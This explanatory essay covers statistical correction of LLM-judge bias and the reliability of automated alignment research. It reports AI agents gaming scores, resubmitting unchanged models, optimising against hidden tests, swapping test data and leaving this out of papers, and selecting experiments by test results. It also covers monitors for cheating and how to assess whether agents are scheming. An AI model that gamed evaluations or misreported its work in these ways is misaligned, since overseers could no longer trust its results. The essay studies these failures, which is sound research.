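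In a comparison between conditions A and B, each judge has to score the same proportion of A as of B. Otherwise, differences between judges will appear as a difference between conditions.

Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Zhu and colleagues make this explicit by measuring each judge's error relative to the panel's average rather than the truth. Suppose three judges report concealment rates of 10.5%, 12.5% and 14.5% in condition B, where the true rate is 30%. Their average is 12.5%, and their agreement makes the result look reliable.

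Language models often make the same errors. For each pair of models, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera took the tweets that at least one had miscoded and calculated the share that both had miscoded. The average was 52%, compared with the 13% expected if the models' mistakes were unrelated. Five model and prompt combinations all miscoded the same 298 tweets, about a tenth of the total. RoBERTa, a small older model that the researchers had trained on the human codes, coded 182 of those correctly. Adding a very different kind of model can therefore correct more errors than adding another chatbot, but a majority vote would have discarded RoBERTa's correct codes because it was outnumbered five to one.

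### Correcting with a measured λ

To remove a bias that the judges share, researchers need to compare the judges with something else, usually a human-coded sample. The simplest correction is to divide the measured difference by λ, as described earlier, which restores the true difference if the judge is equally accurate in both conditions.

The correction fails for the judge whose sensitivity falls from 90% in condition A to 30% in condition B. This judge therefore reports 13.5% for A and 12.5% for B, a difference of −1 point. Dividing that difference by the judge's λ in A, 0.85, gives −1.2 points, which still has the wrong sign.

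Researchers can instead correct each condition with its own error rates. In B, the judge's λ is 0.30 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.25. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from the reported 12.5% leaves 7.5%, and dividing that by 0.25 gives the correct 30%. But dividing by such a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In a human-coded sample with 30 concealments, this judge would catch nine on average. The estimate for B would be 50% if it caught six and 21% if it caught twelve.

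Researchers also can't safely reuse λ from an earlier study. Schultzberg notes that they need new human labels if the judge's version, prompt or criteria change in ways that affect its accuracy. Even an unchanged judge may have a different λ for a new version of an agent, because the set of tasks the agent solves shifts, as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* describes.

### Design-based supervised learning

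A more robust correction doesn't require researchers to estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call it design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, researchers code a random sample of the transcripts by hand and calculate:

corrected rate = model's rate in all transcripts + average human-minus-model gap in the sample

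The gap for a transcript is 1 if people find concealment and the model doesn't, −1 if only the model finds it, and 0 if they agree.

In condition B, the model marks concealment in 12.5% of the 1,000 transcripts. Suppose people code a random 100 of them and find concealment in 30, while the model marked 12 of the same 100. The average gap is (30 − 12) ÷ 100, or 18 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12.5% + 18% = 30.5%.

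The full method does this one transcript at a time, so that researchers can use the results in a regression or other analysis. Each transcript gets a corrected value:

corrected value = predicted code + (human code − predicted code) ÷ chance of being sampled

The second part applies only to transcripts that people have coded. Each transcript in B had a 1 in 10 chance of being sampled. If people find concealment in a sampled transcript that the model labeled 0, its corrected value is 0 + (1 − 0) ÷ 0.1 = 10, because it stands for about ten similar transcripts, most of which nobody has read. A value of 10 makes no sense for a single transcript, but the average of the corrected values is again 30.5%.

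In the example, the predicted code is the language model's own code. Egami and colleagues instead train a statistical model to predict the human code from the language model's code and other information about the text. They train it on one part of the human-coded sample and apply it to another, so a text's human code never influences the prediction for that text. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes the approach as closely related to prediction-powered inference, a method from statistics.

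The correction works however biased the model is, even if its errors differ between conditions, because it relies on how researchers chose the sample rather than on assumptions about the errors. Each text's chance of being selected has to be known and above zero, but the chances can differ, so researchers can sample rare or difficult cases more heavily. As Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn, the correction fails if researchers code whichever texts are easiest, newest or most ambiguous without knowing how likely each was to be chosen. The human codes also have to be right. If people read polite concealment as disclosure, the correction will move the estimate towards their mistake.

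### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The 30.5% estimate depends on which 100 transcripts people coded. Suppose that nine of the 12 transcripts the model marked were among the 30 concealments that people found. The gap is then 1 for 21 transcripts, −1 for three and 0 for the other 76. This gives a standard error of about 4.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 39%. The model's uncorrected figure of 12.5% is well below this range.

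Using only the 100 human codes, the researchers would have estimated 30%, with a margin of error of 9.0 points either way. The corrected estimate has a margin of 8.9 points. The model's codes for the other 900 transcripts added almost nothing because this model is so poor at finding concealment in B. A model with a sensitivity of 90% would shrink the margin to about 5.5 points, which would otherwise require coding about 260 transcripts by hand. After the correction, a less accurate model no longer biases the estimate, but it saves less human work.

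Each condition needs its own human-coded sample. If the researchers coded transcripts only from B and added the same 18 points to A, they would get 31.5% for A and 30.5% for B, and the difference would still be −1 point. Pooling the two samples and adding the average gap to both rates would fail in the same way, because adding the same number to both rates doesn't change the difference between them.

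Suppose they also code 100 transcripts from A and find 10 concealments, while the model marked 14 in the same transcripts. The corrected rate for A is 13.5% − 4 points = 9.5%, and the difference between conditions is 21 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. This shows that concealment is more common in B, but not whether it is twice or four times as common.

### What the correction costs

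Egami and colleagues tested their correction method on 17 existing labelling tasks, using 100 human labels for each. In detecting misinformation, the language model was right 77.6% of the time, but its estimate of the misinformation rate was biased by 9 percentage points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 0.6% of the time. The correction removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true rate 96.2% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone. For toxicity, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with the human labels alone.

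Baumann and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict. They compared 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels, which differed in how they chose the texts, selected the model and combined the two sets of labels. The main results were these:

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| Add human labels to the model's without correcting | False positives in 30–38% of cases with no real difference |
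| Correct the model's labels | Far fewer false positives, but up to 60 percentage points more missed effects than without correction |
| Use 100 human labels alone | False positives in about 10% of cases |
| Use 1,000 human labels alone | Wrong conclusions about 20% of the time overall |

They conclude that 100 human labels control false positives better than 100,000 model labels. This is true, but partly because such a small sample rarely gives any significant result. With 50 human-coded transcripts from each condition, researchers would have about a 73% chance of detecting a difference between concealment rates of 10% and 30%, but only about a 12% chance of detecting one between 10% and 15%.

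The 60-point increase in missed effects is measured against uncorrected labels, which missed fewer effects because their confidence intervals were too narrow. The narrow intervals also explain why those labels produced so many false positives. Some of the increase therefore comes from reporting the uncertainty accurately. It still matters for safety researchers, who may care more about overlooking a dangerous difference than about investigating a false one.

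More surprisingly, human labels alone did better on average than human labels combined with corrected model labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's newer results help explain this. The correction brought every estimate for the legislators' tweets close to the human result. But when people had coded only 10% of the tweets, the corrected confidence interval was 84% wider with the worst model than with the human codes alone, and 20% wider with the best. The worst model mislabelled 48% of the tweets. When a model is wrong that often, the gap between its codes and the human ones can vary more from text to text than the human codes do, so including its codes adds noise.

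Combining three open models made the intervals 23% narrower than those from the best single model, but only about as narrow as those from the human codes alone. So even the best arrangement of models saved no human work on this task, although models would be more useful on a task they could do well.

Researchers can use a pilot sample to estimate whether the model will help. The simple correction is more precise than human coding alone if the human-minus-model difference varies less than the human codes. Choosing the model that agrees best with the human codes in the sample also helps a little. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, this reduced wrong conclusions by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

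### The UK AI Security Institute's alternative

Design-based supervised learning corrects an estimate without explaining what was wrong with the judge. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have developed a method that tries to do both. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, put human and automated scores into a single regression, which estimates how much each score depends on who gave it and what they were scoring. Applied to the invented experiment, it would be:

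score = baseline + grader effect + condition effect + grader-by-condition effect

The grader effect is the overall difference between the judge and people, as when the judge is always stricter. The condition effect is the contrast between A and B. The last term, the interaction, measures differential error directly, by showing whether the gap between the judge and people differs between A and B. *Skewed Score* uses such a term to test whether judges favour answers from their own model. Researchers can add terms to test, for example, whether a judge gives longer answers higher scores or whether graders disagree more about some items than others.

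For yes-or-no codes, the regression uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of a rate divided by one minus that rate. In condition A, the judge reports 13.5% and the true rate is 10%, so the judge is 0.34 too high on this scale. In condition B, it reports 12.5% and the true rate is 30%, so it is 1.10 too low. The judge's bias shifts by 1.44 between the conditions. *Skewed Score* mentions a common convention that treats effects between −0.18 and 0.18 as too small to matter. The shift in this example is eight times that limit.

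The regression is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, along with their probabilities. This is useful when there are few human scores, because a wide range shows that researchers can't yet rule out a serious bias. Unlike ordinary agreement measures such as kappa, the regression can separate random disagreement from a consistent tendency to score one condition lower. The Institute has released software for it, called HiBayes.

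The method still needs human scores from both conditions, and it depends more on assumptions than design-based supervised learning does. For example, if the judge misses only politely worded concealments, a regression with no term for politeness may detect the bias without identifying its cause. The examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how to do the analysis but not how well it works with real judges. Researchers who mainly need an unbiased estimate of the contrast would do better with a random human-coded sample and the simpler correction. The regression is more useful for finding which part of a judge's prompt or codebook to fix.

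## What happens in automated alignment research

A human-coded sample can correct a judge's errors if people have already decided what to compare and how to measure it. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and when it is automated, AI agents make some of those decisions too. An agent can now propose an experiment, run it, analyse the outputs and report the result, so one model's interpretation of the data can influence every step.

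Suppose researchers ask such an agent to reduce concealment under the prompt in condition B. The agent tries various training methods, and a judge scores the transcripts of each newly trained model. As before, the judge misclassifies polite concealment as partial disclosure, so at the start it reports 12% concealment when the true rate is 30%. One training method makes the model polite whenever it conceals a mistake. The judge now reports 0%, although the true rate is still 30%. A method that halves every kind of concealment would score 6%, so the agent will choose the method that makes concealment polite without reducing it.

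This can happen even if the agent doesn't cheat. When it tries hundreds of methods and keeps the one with the best score, it tends to select a method that the judge overrates. Random error has a similar effect. If 150 methods are equally good and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of three points, the best score will be about eight points too high on average.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

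Researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme built a system of this kind, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Its agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper, which the system froze before any result came in so that the agent couldn't change its rationale afterwards. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that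 the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has a closed fraction of 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. With fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an ordinary average would be 0.33 and would hide the failure on the third benchmark.

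People chose the failures and the benchmarks. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. Claude models did much of the remaining work.

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Survey the literature | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Propose and run methods | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Approve code and look for cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Score the benchmarks | Fixed rules for some, model judges for others |
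| Hold and judge the final test conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The system worked well on the problems it was given. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods and tested those they chose with Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated conversations. These methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. Their gains on the held-out benchmarks also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

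Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

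In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on Petri alignment, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent was optimising the Petri score in this test, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

Claude models fill many roles in the study, so they may share blind spots, although the study doesn't show that any affected the results. If Sonnet 4.6 doesn't classify some behaviour as deceptive, it may not elicit that behaviour in a test conversation or penalise it when judging. The count of cheating attempts may be too low for a similar reason. Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. If the monitor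 caught only half of the real cases, the true rate would be almost 5%.

### A drop that the capability check missed

This system erased one real difference, which we know about because the researchers published the underlying figures. To reject any method that made a model less capable, they tested general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, the check couldn't detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

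The winning methods for all ten failures lowered the score for following instructions. For five of the failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, yet every method passed.

Requiring the intervals not to overlap can miss drops that an ordinary significance test would flag. At these sample sizes, an ordinary test would detect a difference of about eight or nine points, so it would probably have flagged those five drops. There was also a drop in all ten failures. If training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this would be roughly one in a thousand. The real probability is somewhat higher, because the comparisons use the same questions and some share an untrained model.

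The pass-or-fail verdicts alone do not show the drop. The researchers acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". The current version of the paper says the methods "largely" preserve capability, where the earlier *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* said in places simply that they preserve it.

The researchers also acknowledge that their benchmarks are only stand-ins for how a model behaves in real use, and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They add that the method needs a failure that someone can already measure. New or rare failures may have no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to optimise. In the invented experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the overall rate of concealment would have almost no reason to notice the three falsified logs.

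A held-out test may not catch every shortcut either. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The aim was to close the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap after spending seven days tuning existing methods, while the agents closed 97% in five days.

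The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but a second method failed on coding. Another leading method did not clearly improve results on Anthropic's production systems, perhaps because the researchers had adapted it poorly. The agents also found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. Methods that exploited such patterns also succeeded on the harder test data, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

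### Reading hundreds of submissions

Even when the scores are reliable, someone has to work out what the agents did. The AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact published three case studies on this problem in 2026. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and made about 200 submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. A hidden test scored the submissions, and a leaderboard ranked them.

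The researchers also used "check-ins", in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy about its work. A judge model then scored, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researcher wanted.

The first task was to teach a model made-up combinations of concepts without making it less coherent. The check-ins revealed that one agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor, and another had begun optimising directly against the hidden test. A third had concluded that the scores were mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky one. The researcher had at first thought that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work, and the steadily rising scores supported this.

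In the second task, agents had to train a model to keep a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular trigger) after further training. The original test was too easy, so the agents developed harder ones and used them to improve their methods. Arcadia's researchers considered this by far the most successful run. But the agents' descriptions became very hard to follow. For example, one submission's title included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

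The third task had no clear measure of success. Agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and a model judge scored the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had decided that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. The researchers intervened, but the agents kept trying to raise the score.

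A rerun of this task looked just as bad, and the researcher dismissed it entirely, but this time the check-ins showed some real work. After a restart, one agent had stopped resubmitting rivals' posts and collected data from an online forum for alignment research. It went back to trying to raise its score once it lost first place on the leaderboard.

In both cases, a single verdict on a whole run hid differences within it. The favourable verdict in the first task hid repeated attempts to get a lucky score, and the unfavourable verdict in the third hid a period of genuine research. People made both judgements, and the differences were between agents or stages of a run, not between experimental conditions. The obscure descriptions are only a related risk, since Arcadia doesn't report that any of them led to a wrong conclusion.

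Arcadia's researchers warn that an agent can answer the check-ins falsely, and they report no comparison between the judge's scores and human coding. They found the misbehaviour by looking where the scores fell, so they could have missed episodes that the judge scored highly. A reader also pointed out that one check-in question, which asked whether the agent would behave differently without competition, may itself change how the agent describes its goal. Repeated submissions are stronger evidence than the check-ins because anyone with the records can count them.

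Arcadia is less sure of its explanations than of its observations. Its researchers think the backdoor run went well because the agents could gain nothing from the original test and so pursued the purpose of the task instead. A rerun with one fewer agent went similarly, but two runs of one task can't establish the cause. The researchers also suspect that someone who already has a view of a run will ask an AI to look for what they expect to find, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the case studies. They acknowledge that fixing the blog post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged the agents to misbehave.

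### When the paper leaves out what happened

Some systems also write up their results as a scientific paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four common research mistakes. They invented a puzzle that the underlying models were unlikely to have seen in training. In the puzzle, a hidden rule determines which sequences of coloured shapes are accepted.

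| Possible mistake | What the two systems did |
|---|---|
| Choosing favourable benchmarks | Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of cases, whatever the order. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous scores, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%. |
| Training on the test data | Neither did this, but both sometimes used part of the supplied data, or data they had made up, without saying so in the paper. |
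| Reporting only the most flattering measure | Neither appeared to do this, but the order in which the task listed the measures affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported. |
| Selecting experiments by their test results | Both did this. |

Luo and colleagues secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data of its own, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. Someone reading only the papers that left this out couldn't tell whether a score came from the intended test or a different one.

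To test how the systems selected experiments, the researchers gave each of them five candidates ranked from best to worst. They then reversed the candidates' test scores but left the training and validation scores alone. A sound procedure would ignore this change, because it would use the test set only for a final check. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom-ranked candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

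Luo and colleagues next tested whether an automated auditor could detect the four mistakes. For each mistake, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine them.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Flawed projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

The auditor did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. Its λ, the factor by which equal error shrinks a difference, was about 0.03. With the logs and code, λ was 0.48, which is much better but still poor for screening. If 100 of 1,000 papers contained one of these mistakes, the auditor would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag about 270 others.

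The experiment doesn't separate the value of the logs from that of the code, because the auditor received both at once. The researchers also inserted some of the mistakes themselves, and natural ones may be harder or easier to find. The two systems and the auditor all used models that are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current tools, though even a better model can't find information that the paper omits.

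### Similar problems in 2026

Newer studies have found the same kind of gap between what agents do and what they report. *Beyond Execution* (2026) examined 30 attempts to reproduce published experiments. The most common failures were leaving part of the experiment undone (53.3%) and quietly weakening its design (20.0%), and checking that the code ran without crashing would not catch either one.

In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured "claim drift", an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and the sources, code or experiments behind it. Their system, which keeps a record linking each claim to its evidence, had drift rates of 3.6% to 16.7%. Three comparison systems did worse on every measure. A mismatch doesn't always erase a difference between conditions, so these rates indicate only how often the risk of this arises.

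Agents may also report real results selectively. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites two case studies from 2026 that point to this rather than to invented results. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists a related failure, in which an agent notices contrary evidence during the analysis but ignores it in the conclusions. The project's logs would then contain evidence missing from the paper.

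*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested whether auditing agents could catch errors that researchers had inserted into reports. In one report, the researchers changed the rate at which a classifier confused two rare classes from 43% to 34%. Only five of nine auditors noticed. The correct figure was in the output of a computer notebook but not in the main results table, so auditors could miss it even with access to the records. Because the error was planted, the test shows that auditors can miss a distorted result, but not how often agents distort one.

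Auditors' warnings can also be hard to interpret. In a preregistered test, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) followed up 20 warnings about general programming code classed as correct. The code's output differed from a reference solution's in two cases and matched it on every usable input in nine. The other nine yielded no valid input to test, so the researchers could neither confirm nor dismiss them.

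### Errors that many studies share

Developers may eventually rely on thousands of automated studies to decide whether a new AI system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents doing the research have no intention of sabotaging it. The paper comes from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute. Its argument runs as follows:

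1. Before deploying a new agent, developers need an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the agent isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Developers can't safely test a very capable agent by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it reveals about the agent.
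3. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason.
4. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks, so some errors will escape notice whether people or agents do the research.
5. Errors in the agents' research will probably be harder to notice.
6. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. In this case, developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

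Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do these tasks reliably the first time. Human approval isn't a good enough training signal, and the main alternatives still have unsolved problems.

Agents' errors may be harder to notice because training on human approval removes only the errors that people spot. Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes, produce more work than people can review carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes.

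Shared mistakes can distort an assessment even if every study reports its own uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all rest on the same theory of how agents behave. To illustrate how much this can matter with invented numbers, suppose we start with a 50% probability that the agent is scheming. A safe agent passes every paper's test, and a scheming agent passes each test half the time. If the papers are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

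Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. Its chance of passing all ten becomes:

0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

The probability that the agent is scheming is then 0.101 ÷ (1 + 0.101), or about 9%. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%, just as adding transcripts doesn't remove a single judge's error.

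Besides agents, Bowkis and colleagues mention other sources of shared error, including biases common to human reviewers and assumptions and methods used throughout a field. Some of these links between studies are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be unknown. The links can also change suddenly if a new agent has an ability that many earlier studies assumed agents lacked.

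Some evidence suggests that automated researchers make similar choices. In Anthropic's study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own improved answers, and 95% of those for power seeking trained it on preferences between answers. Arcadia's two blog-post runs used different Claude models, but both used Claude's share of the code contributions to a safety-testing tool as their main evidence. Similar choices aren't necessarily shared mistakes, since several agents may choose a method because it works. None of these studies measured how often errors coincide across automated alignment papers, so the harm from shared errors is a risk that hasn't been demonstrated.

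### Replies to the argument

One reply in the public discussion of the paper is that people will know AI-generated research is unreliable and give it less weight. The main harm would then be lost productivity, because a million automated papers might change people's minds only as much as a few thousand human ones. Decision-makers would stay close to their original views instead of becoming falsely confident.

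This objection is strong if people discount the body of research as a whole, but weaker if they discount each paper separately. In the example, each pass halves the odds of scheming relative to safety. Suppose a cautious reader divides the odds by only 1.2 for each paper. After ten papers, the reader's probability of scheming is about 14%, which is suitably cautious. After 100 papers, it is about one in 80 million, although the chance that the shared theory is false hasn't changed.

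In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which predates the Institute's paper, Carlsmith (2025) argues more optimistically that much experimental alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has generally progressed, but attribute this to repeated correction more than to good individual judgement. They therefore disagree partly about how many mistakes researchers can find through safe experiments before deploying a system. Carlsmith's view is more convincing about bugs and failed replications than about whether an honesty test predicts what a much more capable agent will do.

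Another reader, who works on testing physical AI systems such as robots, thinks the hardest part of the problem is smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers can measure which situations their tests have covered and search systematically for ones they have missed. This would make part of a vague judgement about safety measurable. The reader concedes that it wouldn't solve the problem of combining related evidence or show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

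Anthropic's researchers avoid some of the problem by choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure. They argue that this work is comparatively safe to automate because evaluations fixed in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a method works. This helps because an agent can't redefine success after seeing its results. But people still have to judge whether the evaluations measure the right things precisely enough. The capability check shows that a rule fixed in advance can pass a model that has become noticeably worse at following instructions.

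## How to design a pipeline that keeps the distinctions

Anthropic's capability check followed a rule fixed in advance and still passed models that had become worse at following instructions, because it could detect only large drops. Researchers therefore need to test an automated pipeline as well as plan it, so that they know which differences it can detect and how often it reports differences that don't exist. The table lists the main safeguards in the order a researcher would use them.

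| Safeguard | Failure it guards against | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the contrast, codes, model, prompt and exclusions | Choosing an analysis for its result; merging codes that distinguish the conditions | Experiments for the choice of analysis, reasoning for the merging |
| Remove condition labels | Judging a condition by its name | Experiments |
| Randomise the order | Drift; favouring the first answer shown | Experiments for paired answers, reasoning for drift |
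| Have a classifier guess the condition | Clues that remain after blinding | Experiments show that clues remain, but not how much they bias coding |
| Plant a known difference | Missed or merged differences | Experiments |
| Compare two random halves of one condition | Invented differences | Experiments on a simpler version, reasoning for this one |
| Report counts, links and an "other" category | Omitted or overstated findings | Mostly reasoning |
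| Have people read a random sample | Rare behaviour that the codebook doesn't cover | Mathematics |

### Before coding starts

A plan for the invented experiment could fit on one page. It would state the contrast (the difference in concealment between A and B), the smallest difference that matters (say, 10 percentage points) and the codes that must stay separate, such as partial disclosure and concealment. It would also specify the model, the prompt, the rule for excluding transcripts and the result that will count as a difference.

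The rules about exclusions and results matter because an AI agent may bend them to please its user. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people analyse tests of two versions of a product. In some sessions, it recommended removing data from unfavourable days. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents were prompted to choose the result closest to a hypothesis from several defensible analyses. One agent's estimates barely changed, but it almost always concluded that the hypothesis was right. Researchers can prevent this by deciding beforehand which estimates would support the hypothesis.

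The model and prompt need to be fixed in advance because *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* found that small changes to either could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Preregistration, a public commitment to an analysis before collecting data, offers less protection than usual here because a researcher can try dozens of prompts on an existing model and then preregister the one that worked.

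*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes that researchers commit to using a model that nobody has released yet. Its test used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. In about 73% of cases, a combination that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next, so about a quarter of the false results remained. The next model may also code the data less accurately, so researchers would have to check it against human codes again.

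The proposal includes a template, also useful with existing models, in which researchers specify the exact prompt and settings, what counts as a valid output, and the share of invalid outputs at which they will abandon the model. Fang and colleagues recommend choosing a target for agreement with human codes before coding starts, based on what the study needs, and keeping the human-coded sample out of the prompt. In an experiment, the sample should cover both conditions, and the automated coder should have to meet the target in each.

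### Hiding the condition

Recent agents can reach different conclusions from identical data when only a label changes. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested four agents on invented datasets about medicine, elections and war, in 1,800 runs. In the medical task, the data showed that an exposure caused cancer. The exposure was labeled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X".

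GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful in 100% of the alcohol runs but only 12% of the vaccination runs. Claude Opus 4.8 chose an unsuitable analysis, which hid some of the harm, in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccination runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it under either label. Across the three subjects, agents were most likely to reach a positive conclusion when the label matched their existing beliefs and least likely when it contradicted them, with the neutral label in between. Clearer instructions raised GLM-5.2's figure for vaccination from 12% to 46%, but a large gap remained.

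A researcher who wants to know what the data show can't easily tell how much of these agents' conclusion came from the label. Prior knowledge isn't always a defect, though, and the agents were analysing numbers rather than coding transcripts.

*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers replace names with neutral codes, list subtler clues that could reveal the same information, and compare the results of the analysis with and without the names. When Claude ranked genes as possible targets for cancer drugs, hiding the gene names changed 16% of its top 20 choices. KRAS, a well-known cancer gene, fell from first to fifth for colorectal cancer. With or without the names, Claude found the same number of targets that approved drugs already use. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, so the comparison also needs a repeated run with nothing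 changed.

In the invented experiment, researchers would remove the system prompt, the condition's name, and any file names or run numbers that differ between A and B. A program should then check that none of these remain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, compares each prompt with passages from the text that should be hidden and stops the run if it finds a match. An exact search misses paraphrases, so people should also read a few complete prompts. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, an audit of the judges' prompt found information that human raters had never received.

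Order can give a condition an advantage too. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges compared two answers and then saw them again in the opposite order. They kept their verdict in 64.8% of comparisons, chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0%, and chose whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Researchers who compare answers in pairs should therefore show each pair in both orders. If the coder reads one transcript at a time, randomly mixing transcripts from the two conditions spreads any drift in the coding across both.

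### Testing whether the blinding worked

Transcripts can reveal their condition even without a label. To check for this, researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, on some transcripts from conditions A and B, then test whether it can predict the condition of the rest. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses this method to measure how much two collections of text differ. It recommends a small language model over a word-counting program, which would miss differences in grammar and style.

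Another option is to have a language model guess what the researchers have hidden. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) does this with medical trials. It compares each guess with the true treatment and with a treatment from a randomly chosen comparison, which shows how often a guess would match by luck. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), ten attackers tried to identify disguised stock-market data and recovered both the stock and the date at most 1.5% of the time.

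The test can mislead when the conditions differ in the behaviour under study. In the invented experiment, a classifier given only each transcript's correct code could guess "A" for every partial disclosure and "B" for every concealment, and be right 60% of the time even with perfect blinding. Researchers should run the test on transcripts with the same code, such as full disclosures, so that any success must come from something other than the code.

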